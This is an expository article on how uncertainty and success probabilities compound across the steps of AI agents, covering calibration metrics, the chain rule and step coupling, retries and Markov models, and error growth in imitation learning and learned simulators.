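# How Uncertainty Combines Across the Steps of AI Decisions

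## What it means for uncertainty to combine across steps

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions and responding to the results. Almost everything it acts on is an estimate. It may infer from a camera image that a person is present, from a database search that it has found the right customer, or from a confirmation message that a change went through. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and the agent bases later estimates on earlier ones. Research on how such uncertainties combine comes from reliability engineering, statistics and robotics, and more recently from work on agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The practical question is how much to trust an action, or a whole attempt at a task, given what we know about its parts.

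This section uses two small examples throughout. The first is a delivery robot driving along a pavement. One part of its software, or module, detects a person ahead, another predicts where that person will walk, and a planner picks a speed. Pedestrian flows and obstacles make even the travel time of such a robot highly uncertain (Tong, 2025, *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots*).

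The other case is an office agent that runs on an LLM. A customer emails to change a delivery address, and the agent reads the request, looks up the customer's record, updates the address and reports back. Each action and the observation it returns make up one step, and the whole attempt is a run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, a flight-booking agent that must either finalise a reservation or first ask about dates, budget and layovers.

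### Series and parallel

Estimates combine in series when each one relies on the one before. If the robot's detector misses the person, the predictor can't work out the person's path and the planner won't slow the robot down for them. If the office agent opens the wrong record, even a flawless edit introduces an error into that record. Engineers use the term "series system" for a system that works only if all of its parts work.

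Estimates combine in parallel when several sources bear on one question. The robot may use both a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to detect whether someone is there. The office agent may match a record on both the customer's name and an order number. The textbook example in Hillier (2021) is a car with front disc brakes and rear drum brakes. If X is 1 for a set of brakes that works and 0 for a set that fails, the car can stop when 1 − (1 − X₁)(1 − X₂) equals 1, which is the case unless both sets fail. If each set failed one time in ten, independently of the other, both would fail one time in a hundred.

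Either set of brakes can stop the car alone, but two sensors can conflict. If the camera detects a person and the lidar detects empty pavement, the robot's software has to weigh one reading against the other. A second sensor also helps less if the same heavy rain degrades both. Most agents combine parallel and series arrangements. The robot, for example, merges camera and lidar readings in parallel, then passes the merged estimate through a series of steps.

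### Uncertainty that an agent can remove

Some of the robot's uncertainty comes from a poor view. It can't tell whether a shape in the dusk is a person or a postbox, but a few more camera frames would show which it is. If it is a person, more frames still might not show which way they will turn at the corner, because they may not have decided yet. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information could remove it and aleatoric if it could not.

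Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends heavily on who is judging it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (their term for aleatoric) if not. For an agent that can ask questions, the classification changes from one moment to the next. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric if the conversation stops there, because nothing in it can resolve the ambiguity, but it becomes epistemic if the agent can ask which country the user means. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe the same difficulty with tools: noise from an unreliable online service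 is aleatoric when it arrives, yet the agent can often reduce it by repeating the query or checking another source.

Young (2026) gives a small proof of this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose there are two locations and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At location A, every observation is a fair coin flip, independent of the bit. At location B, the observation is the bit itself. An agent that must predict what it will see at B can collect a million observations at A and learn nothing about the bit, while a single observation at B removes all of its uncertainty. Whether more data would help therefore depends on which data. The office agent can be in the same position. Rereading the email will not reveal which of two accounts the customer means, but asking the customer will.

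Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty measures. Suppose a model has narrowed its beliefs to two possibilities, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that the model's epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum if measured by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates largely measured the same thing.

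The labels are still useful as a rough guide to action, since an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user and a missing fact is a reason to look it up. But in the middle of a run, an agent probably does better to ask directly what it could do now to reduce its uncertainty, and how much effort that would take.

### Counting successes over two steps

Suppose someone watches the office agent handle 100 requests and notes whether it read each request correctly and whether it then opened the right record. An agent can misread what the customer wants and still open the right customer's record, so all four combinations of right and wrong occur. The counts are invented.

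| | Right record | Wrong record | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request read correctly | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Request misread | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The marginal success probability of a step is its probability of success regardless of what happened at other steps. From the totals, it is 80% for reading and 78% for the lookup. The conditional success probability of the lookup, given a correct reading, comes from the top row and is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The joint probability that both steps succeed is 72 out of 100, or 72%. The hazard at the lookup is the probability that a run first fails there after a correct reading, which is the remaining 8 out of 80, or 10%.

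The joint probability that the agent reads the request correctly and opens the right record is 80% times 90%, or 72%. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities instead gives about 62%, which is too low because the steps are not independent. If they were, the agent would open the right record equally often whether or not it had read the request correctly. In the table, it does so 90% of the time after a correct reading and 30% of the time after a misreading, perhaps because badly written emails cause both mistakes.

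### Calibration and discrimination

The probabilities an agent attaches to its work can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the standard example, repeated in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Calibration makes the probabilities safe to use in decisions. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, the best policy with perfect probabilities is to carry one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu show that the same threshold is best for any calibrated forecast, even one that is far from the best possible.

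*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains that calibrated probabilities over a set of events add up to the number of events that occur, but don't indicate which ones. Telling successes from failures depends on discrimination, the degree to which a confidence score ranks successes above failures.

Ten runs are enough to show the three usual measures. Suppose the office agent states 90% confidence on five runs and succeeds on three of them, then states 50% confidence on the other five and succeeds on two.

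Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts runs into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate across bins, weighting each bin by its number of runs. The gaps here are 0.3 (90% confidence against 60% success) and 0.1 (50% against 40%), and each bin holds half the runs, so the ECE is 0.2, where 0 is perfect.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a success adds 0.01 to the total and a failure adds 0.81. At 50%, every run adds 0.25. The ten runs add up to 2.9, so the score is 0.29. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is lowest when c = p, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

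AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the failure has higher confidence in 4, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6.

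We can compare these scores with two alternatives. One keeps the agent's sorting of runs but corrects the labels, replacing 90% with 60% and 50% with 40%. The other assigns every run the base rate, the overall frequency of success, which is 50%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own, 90% or 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Corrected labels, 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
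| Base rate, always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Always stating the base rate gives perfect calibration and a better Brier score than the agent's own confidence. But it can't help a person choose which runs to check, since every run gets the same number. The agent's own confidence is badly calibrated but contains a little information about which runs will fail.

Foster and Hart (2022) make the same point in *Calibeating* with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, while another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. The scores differ because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each label and how often the event happened in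 cases with that label. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes among cases with the same label. For the ten runs, the calibration score is 0.05 and the refinement score is 0.24. Correcting the labels removes the 0.05, but reducing the 0.24 requires better knowledge of which runs will fail.

Some researchers replace refinement with resolution, which measures how far the success rates of the different groups lie from the base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an odd consequence in a task where people judge whether a blood cell is a "blast" (an immature cell) and half of the cells are blasts. Answering 50% every time gives zero resolution, but being certain and wrong about every cell gives the maximum, because the answers still separate the two kinds of cell perfectly. AUROC would be 0 in that case, so it does show that the answers are reversed.

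A more serious weakness of ECE is that tiny changes in confidence can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common cases, one that always fails and one that always succeeds. Stating 50% for both gives an ECE of 0. Stating 49% for the failure and 51% for the success is, if anything, an improvement, yet ECE jumps to 0.49. Whether this jump appears after binning depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal bins, both forecasts can fall in the middle bin, which brings ECE back to 0, but an even number puts a boundary between them and the jump remains. ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning rule, and a small difference in ECE between two methods may mean very little.

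Two methods of scoring a real agent's actions can also have the same calibration error but differ in discrimination. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score the actions a web-browsing agent proposed on 232 live tasks. They compared one baseline with their own method, which shows GPT-4.1 records of similar past actions. Both had an ECE of 0.254, and the Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.261 for the baseline and 0.258 for their method. But the baseline had an AUROC of 0.441, which is worse than guessing, while their method reached 0.751.

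### A step, an action and a run

All of these measures need an outcome to check the confidence against, and an agent has at least three to choose from.

Confidence in an action is a forecast, made before the agent acts, of whether the action will help. It depends on things the agent may be unable to see. For example, Zeng and colleagues describe a shell command (an instruction typed to an operating system) that is valid and relevant but fails because a file or permission is missing. They call their forecast "step-level" confidence, though usage varies a good deal between papers. Confidence in an action also depends on what is at stake. The robot may be only 60% sure that it has detected a person and still be nearly certain that slowing down is safe. Even if it is 99% sure, it may still be unsure whether its current speed is safe, because the person might step in any direction.

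Confidence in a step is assessed after the observation, for example by asking whether a lookup returned the right record. This requires deciding what counts as success, and Lin and colleagues contrast two conventions. Under the first, a step succeeds if it met its own local goal, which is fairly easy to check at the time. Under the second, a step succeeds if the run can still reach its goal afterwards. This is closer to what we care about, but nobody can observe it directly at that point.

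Confidence in a run is an estimate of run reliability, the probability that the whole attempt achieves its goal. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) contrasts the question "do I know the capital of France?" with whether an agent can fix a bug through a series of file edits, commands and tests. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trains agents to state this probability at every step, reasoning that long tasks have many valid routes and that the correctness of a single step is often ill-defined.

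A run can succeed even if a step fails, for instance when the database times out and the agent retries. It can also fail even when every step looked fine. The grading instructions in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) count a customer-service run as a failure if the agent skipped a confirmation or did something the task did not ask for, so an office agent that makes a perfect edit without a required confirmation has failed. According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), existing methods typically use confidence in the last action. This is a poor substitute for confidence in the whole run. The office agent's last action is to write "your address has been updated", and it can be very confident in that sentence even if it changed the wrong record.

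Adding up uncertainty over the steps also does not give the reliability of a run. Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a run by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The run's total entropy is the entropy of the initial request plus, for each step, the entropy of the action and of the observation, given what came before. This sum is exact, but it measures how hard the run is to predict, and an unpredictable run can still be safe. For example, the entropy would be high if the office agent could word its reply in twenty equally good ways, even though any of them would serve the customer.

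## Multiplying success probabilities along a chain

The simplest estimate of a run's reliability is p^N, the chance that all N steps succeed if each succeeds with probability p. At 99% per step, that chance is 82% over 20 steps and falls below 50% at 69 steps. The formula is a special case of what engineers call Lusser's law, which multiplies the reliabilities of all the parts in a series system.

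Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. Reliability falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, so raising the success rate per step, p, from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps at which reliability reaches 50% from 69 to 693. They use this to argue that small gains per step can produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper limit of e^(−εN) on the reliability of a run of N steps with a failure rate of ε per step. With a 1% failure rate, a run of 100 steps therefore succeeds at most 37% of the time.

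These results assume that every step has the same success probability, that steps are independent, and that a single failure makes the whole run fail. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiment contradicts the assumption of equal probabilities. They had models look up one number per turn and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

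### The exact rule

Unequal steps are easy to handle, since we can multiply p₁, p₂ and so on instead of using one p throughout. Dependence needs a different kind of probability. The chain rule gives the exact answer:

R = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × P(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

Each factor is 1 minus the hazard at that step. The rule holds however the steps depend on each other, as long as a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. For the office agent's first two steps, it gives 80% × 90% = 72%, which matches the earlier count. Multiplying the marginals, 80% and 78%, gives too low a result because the lookup's 78% is its success rate across all runs, including those that had already failed because of a misreading.

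Marginal rates are much easier to collect than conditional ones. An operator can estimate a marginal rate by logging every lookup and counting how many worked, but a conditional rate can use only lookups from runs with no earlier failures. Such runs soon become scarce. If 10% of the remaining runs fail at each step, 500 runs leave about 68 for estimating the failure rate at step 20.

### Two steps and one coin

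Multiplying the steps' marginal success probabilities can give the wrong chance of overall success even when the agent is perfectly calibrated at each step. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose success depends on a single fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. An agent that states 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 1/4, but the true chance that both succeed is 1/2. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the agent is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed.

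For two steps, the correlation ρ between their outcomes supplies exactly the missing information:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. If the steps were independent, the probability would be 0.81.

Even if the correlation between two steps is unknown, their success rates limit the probability that both succeed. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. If each step fails in 10 of 100 runs, the failures might all occur in the same 10 runs, leaving 90 clean, or in 20 different runs, leaving 80. The joint probability is therefore between 0.8 and 0.9. In general, it is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. When both steps are reliable, the product p₁p₂ is close to the lower bound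 (0.81 in this example), so it may clearly underestimate the joint probability but can overestimate it only slightly.

The bounds are wider for longer runs. For 100 steps at 99% each, the chance that every step succeeds is 37% if the steps are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 99% if they are not. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the reliability of a run this long from step success rates alone.

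Knowing the correlation between every pair of steps isn't enough to calculate the chain's success probability either. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed or fail on a separate fair coin flip, and step 3 succeeds exactly when they have the same outcome. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, and multiplying the three success probabilities gives 1/8, but all three steps succeed with probability 1/4. If step 3 instead succeeds exactly when the first two outcomes differ, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the three steps can never all succeed.

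### Why positive coupling makes the product too low

Coupling is the correlation between success at a step and success at all the steps before it. If the marginal success rates stay the same, positive coupling raises run reliability, even when one mistake leads to another, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none.

Suppose any single failure ruins a run, and misreading an email makes every later step more likely to fail. The misreading has already ruined the run, so the later failures don't reduce its chance of success any further. They do lower the later steps' marginal success rates, so multiplying the marginal rates counts the same mistake more than once and gives too low an estimate of the run's chance of success.

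In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. For most models, success fell more steeply than it would if errors were independent, which they attribute to positive correlation between errors. They also derive an upper limit on reliability that falls as the correlation rises.

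A two-step example refutes that limit. With 90% success per step and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 0.78, but the true probability that both steps succeed is 0.855. No form of dependence could bring it below 0.8. The derivation correctly assumes that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failures. But if the average stays fixed, higher variance means more runs with no failures as well as more runs with several. The steep decline in their data is real, but correlation can't explain it if the success rate of each step stays fixed. Steps in long tasks may be harder, or the risk of failure may rise during a run.

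Differences between working conditions are another source of positive coupling. Suppose every step succeeds for certain in half of an agent's sessions and succeeds 98% of the time in the other half, perhaps because a database is slow on some days. The average is 99% per step, so the product over 100 steps is 37%. The actual success rate is 57%, and it never drops below 50%, however long the runs get. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that on very long chains, only the sessions in which no step can fail still succeed.

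Reliability need not fall exponentially even if no session is perfect, contrary to a claim in the same paper. If the success rate per step is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across sessions, the chance of k successes in a row is 1/(k + 1), which falls far more slowly than an exponential.

### How large the error is

Lin and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gap between run reliability and the product of marginals. Write p for a step's marginal success probability and q for its conditional success probability, given that all earlier steps succeeded. The first step has nothing before it, so q₁ = p₁. For three steps, we can get from p₁p₂p₃ to q₁q₂q₃ by replacing one factor at a time:

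q₁q₂q₃ − p₁p₂p₃ = q₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃ + q₁q₂(q₃ − p₃)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation, because the two q₁q₂p₃ terms cancel. In longer runs, each step after the first likewise contributes its gap, q − p, multiplied by the q of every earlier step and the p of every later one.

Suppose the office agent's third step, saving the new address, succeeds 85% of the time overall and 95% of the time when both earlier steps succeed. Run reliability is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684, while the product of marginals is 0.8 × 0.78 × 0.85 = 0.530. The lookup accounts for 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.78) × 0.85 = 0.082 of the 0.154 difference, and the save accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.072.

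Each gap depends on coupling. Let R′ be the probability that all earlier steps succeeded. The covariance between success at this step and a clean record before it is P(both) − pR′, which equals R′(q − p). Dividing by R′, and writing the covariance as the coupling ρ times the two standard deviations, gives

q − p = ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R′)/R′)

For the office agent's lookup, this gives a coupling of 0.58. If coupling is positive at every step, every term in the sum is positive, so the product of marginals is too low.

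The formula also gives an upper limit on the error. Each gap's multiplier is at most 1, so the total error can't exceed the sum of the gaps' absolute values. This limit is useful for short runs. For the three office steps, it is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, and the actual error is 0.154.

The limit is useless on long runs. As clean runs become rare, the last factor in the formula grows, so even weak coupling produces a large gap between q and p. The multipliers that the limit leaves out also shrink, so it counts late gaps at full size when they barely affect the result. In an example from Lin and colleagues with 20 steps and a 10% hazard, a constant coupling of about 0.13 is enough to push the limit above 1, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The exact expression remains valid at any length.

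### Measurements on real runs

Measuring coupling requires labeling each step as right or wrong. Lin and colleagues did this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Its built-in expert planner can compute how many actions remain to the goal from any situation, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number. An agent running on Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, with up to 50 steps per attempt.

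They also built a more artificial test from chains of four unrelated questions, taken from GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). Qwen2.5-32B answered the questions in each chain either in one shared conversation or in separate ones. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right.

| Test | Product of marginals | Share with every step correct | Difference | Upper limit on difference |
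| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, 20 steps | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| ALFWorld, 50 steps | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |
| Four maths questions, shared conversation | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.048 | 0.095 |

In ALFWorld the product was too low, as positive coupling predicts, and by step 50 it was only about half the true figure. The upper limit held, but by then it was too loose to be very informative. Successful runs tended to finish early, so the figures for step 50 probably describe mostly failed runs.

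Part of this coupling comes from the mix of games. The coupling was 0.079 across all attempts, but 0.035 when the researchers compared only repeated attempts at the same game. The higher figure is presumably larger because hard games have more errors at every step. Predicting reliability over a mix of tasks requires including both effects, but the lower figure, which was only just distinguishable from zero, is more suitable for studying whether mistakes cause further mistakes.

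Errors on the chained questions showed little dependence on each other. Only maths in a shared conversation had a measurable correlation between errors, at 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). With separate conversations, the product of marginals for maths was 0.392, close to the observed 0.380. We should expect little dependence when no question uses the answer to another, so the test can't show how strongly errors depend on each other in a working agent. It is more informative about what happens when we multiply a model's stated confidence across steps.

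### Multiplying stated confidence

Multiplying an agent's stated confidences across steps can misestimate the reliability of the whole run for two separate reasons. The stated confidences may differ from the actual success rates, and the product of the actual rates may differ from the run's reliability because the steps' outcomes may not be independent.

For the maths questions in a shared conversation, the stated confidences multiplied to 0.840 on average, but only 0.420 of the chains succeeded. Replacing the confidences with the true success rates lowers the product to 0.372, so overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the error. Coupling offset 0.048 of this, leaving a total error of 0.420 (0.840 − 0.420).

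The stated confidences were between 0.90 and 0.98, while the accuracies were between 0.73 and 0.79, and multiplication made that gap much larger. A simple regression on summaries of the same confidences, with no model of dependence, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for whole chains from 0.420 to 0.145. So when a product of confidences is far too high, positive coupling can't be the cause, and it makes sense to check the confidences themselves.

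The two errors can cancel when they push in opposite directions. In ALFWorld, a constant success rate of about 96.5% per step would reproduce the product of marginals at step 20, and 97.7% would reproduce the true figure. An agent that overstated its success by about one percentage point per step would therefore seem to predict clean runs well. Correcting its step confidence would then make the prediction for the run worse. The actual agent was underconfident about its steps, so both errors pushed the product down.

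Better information can remove the error that dependence causes without changing the formula. In the coin example, suppose the agent can see the coin before it acts. If both steps need heads, the agent states 100% confidence in each step when it sees heads and 0% in each when it sees tails, so the product is always right. If the steps need opposite sides, one confidence is always 0%, so the product is 0%, which is correct because the steps can't both succeed. These confidences are as well calibrated as the constant 50%, but they also reflect the coin that links the steps. The amount of distortion from dependence therefore varies with how much the agent can observe of what links the steps.

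### What counts as a correct step

All of these numbers depend on how we decide whether a step is correct. In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model makes the right update to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If each update succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 updates in a chain are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

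Suppose instead that a step counts as correct only if the running total is right. Ignoring the small chance that two mistakes cancel, one mistake makes every later step wrong, so the marginal success rate at step t is 0.99^t. Multiplying these rates over 20 steps gives 12%, even though the agent is the same and its actual reliability is still 82%.

In ALFWorld, too, the coupling between attempts at the same game varied widely with the label:

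| A step counts as correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It does not move away from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The action is admissible | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| It makes strict progress towards the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The most lenient label is poorly suited to measuring coupling, which is how strongly an agent's errors depend on each other. About 96% of the Llama agent's steps passed under this label, leaving few errors to compare, and the agent's measured coupling of 0.021 could easily be zero. The stricter labels gave clearly positive coupling for both models. A paper that reports a single number for coupling should therefore also report its labelling rule.

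The product is exact by definition under the other convention mentioned earlier, which counts a step as successful if the run can still reach its goal. In the example where the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, step 1 then never succeeds, because even if the coin lands heads, step 2 is certain to fail. The agent's stated 50% for step 1 is therefore no longer calibrated, so the example is no longer a counterexample. But estimating during a run whether a step has succeeded in this sense is as hard as estimating whether the run will succeed.

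People who label failed runs afterwards must also choose where the failure began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM mark the earliest fault that led to the final failure. They compared it with the step that human labellers had called decisive, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The earliest fault came before the decisive step in 37 of 88 runs. Either can reasonably be treated as the point where the failure began, but a hazard curve built from the earliest faults would place more of the risk near the start of the run.

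### When agents retry and repair

The chain rule gives the probability that every step succeeds. That probability equals a run's reliability only if a failed step can't be repaired and a run with no failed steps always reaches its goal. Neither condition holds in ALFWorld. The reported rates imply that about 20 of the Qwen agent's 201 runs with an error still succeeded, and about 68 of the 311 runs without one failed. An agent that never moves away from the goal can still fail to reach it within 50 steps.

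If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability δ and the agent can make r independent attempts, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^r. *Grounded Scaling* multiplies these probabilities along the chain. With δ at 90%, allowing two attempts per step instead of one raises each step's success probability to 99% and that of a 20-step run from 12% to 82%.

That improvement depends on the agent noticing each failure and on the second attempt being independent of the first. Suppose half of the failures have a lasting cause, such as a missing permission, that no retry can fix. Two attempts then raise the step's success rate to only about 95%, and the 20-step run's to 34%. If the total number of retries is fixed, longer runs also have fewer retries per step.

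When an agent can return to earlier work, the number of steps is no longer fixed, so we need a model of how the agent moves between situations. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses an absorbing Markov chain with working states and two final states, success and failure. The method groups the steps in recorded runs into states and counts how often each state leads to each of the others. From these frequencies, we can calculate the chance of eventual success, or of success within a given number of steps.

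A chain with two working states shows the difference. An agent that is on track has a 20% chance of finishing at each step, a 10% chance of going off track and a 70% chance of staying as it is. Off track, it has a 50% chance of recovering, a 20% chance of failing for good and a 30% chance of staying there. Let s be the chance of eventual success from on track and o the chance from off track. Then

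s = 0.2 + 0.7s + 0.1o and o = 0.5s + 0.3o

which gives s = 0.875 and o = 0.625. The chance of finishing without ever going off track is only 0.2/0.3, or 67%, so a calculation that requires a clean run misses about 21 percentage points of reliability.

Such a model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. An agent that has silently opened the wrong record may look on track but be unlikely to succeed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes statistical checks of whether the recorded runs fit this assumption. On held-out data from seven controlled, simulated agent frameworks, the predicted chance of success by each step was off by at most 0.053. The approach has not yet been tested on full records from established agent benchmarks, which are likely to be harder to sort into a few states.

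A limit on steps can matter as much as the ability to recover. With only five steps left, the agent in the example has a 60% chance of success if it is on track and 35% if it is off track, compared with 87.5% and 62.5% without a limit. The Qwen agent in ALFWorld did much worse after an error. In 60% of its runs with an error, it got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of those runs reached the goal. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent had used to undo the mistake.

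## Errors that affect later steps

A mistake can also change the situation an agent faces at its next step. Suppose the delivery robot, which learned to steer from recordings of a skilled operator, drifts towards the kerb. The operator rarely drove there, so the recordings contain little about how to steer back. The robot's next action is more likely to be wrong, which may take it somewhere the recordings cover even less. How fast such errors grow depends largely on whether the agent can get back on course.

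### Learning from an expert's recordings

Imitation learning trains a policy, the rule that picks an agent's actions, to copy an expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation and the expert's response as a training example. These examples come from the expert's runs, but the policy has to act in situations that its own mistakes produce.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much loss this can cause. Suppose the policy differs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, and each step off course adds a loss of at most 1. By step t, the policy has made a mistake with probability at most tε. In the worst case it never recovers, so the expected loss at step t is also at most tε, and the losses over T steps add up to about T²ε/2. Their bound of T²ε is looser because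 it also covers mistakes that cluster at the start of a run.

If a robot has a probability ε = 0.001 of going off course at each step and can't get back on course, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step run and 18.8 in a 200-step run. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the average number of steps off course.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). In their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the trainers run the policy and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. The trainers add these answers to the examples, refit the policy and repeat. The training data then include situations that the policy reaches by making mistakes.

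With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the robot needs ten steps on average to return to its path, it spends 0.9 of 100 steps off course and 1.9 of 200, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run. But if one wrong turn causes damage the expert can't undo, such as a collision with a lorry that destroys the robot, u is as large as the number of steps left and the bound is quadratic in T again.

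In a test on a kart-racing game, a policy cloned from human driving didn't improve with more laps of data because the laps were all much alike. A policy trained with DAgger no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

Later work shows that the quadratic bound can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows in effect that ε need not stay fixed as T grows, because longer demonstrations also contain more training examples. The analysis covers policies trained to maximise the probability of the expert's actions, which is also how language models learn from text. If the expert is deterministic and the policy applies one rule at every step, the probability that the policy ever departs from the expert's actions during a run is at most roughly log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations.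 This bound doesn't depend on the length of the run. The extra penalty is at most this probability times the penalty for a ruined run, so it grows linearly with T if every step can add a penalty of 1, and doesn't grow with T if the run only passes or fails. If the policy needs a separate rule for each step, log(M) itself grows with T, and the advantage disappears.

That argument counts departures from the expert, which suits choices such as which button to press. A steering angle is continuous, so a copy of it is almost never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances. Recordings of the expert's path don't show how the expert's steering would change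 just beside it, and a smooth imitator that gets this response slightly wrong can make a stable system unstable. The result doesn't cover imitators that use history or change their actions abruptly, or experts whose recordings range widely enough. That may help explain why robot builders often do better with policies that output several actions at once.

### Errors inside a learned simulator

Some agents plan by imagining. They learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then feed each prediction back in to look further ahead. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error of 0.01. Starting from a perfectly known state, the error is 0.01 after one step, 0.01L + 0.01 after two, and after T steps

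0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = 0.01 × (L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is 0.01T. L measures how sensitive the system is to small differences in where it starts. It is below 1 for a ball settling in a bowl, where those differences shrink, and above 1 for a broom balanced on a fingertip, where they grow.

This sum assumes that all the new errors push in the same direction. If they are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, their variances add instead, and the typical error is smaller. After 50 steps:

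| L | Errors all in one direction | Independent errors (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 2.6 |

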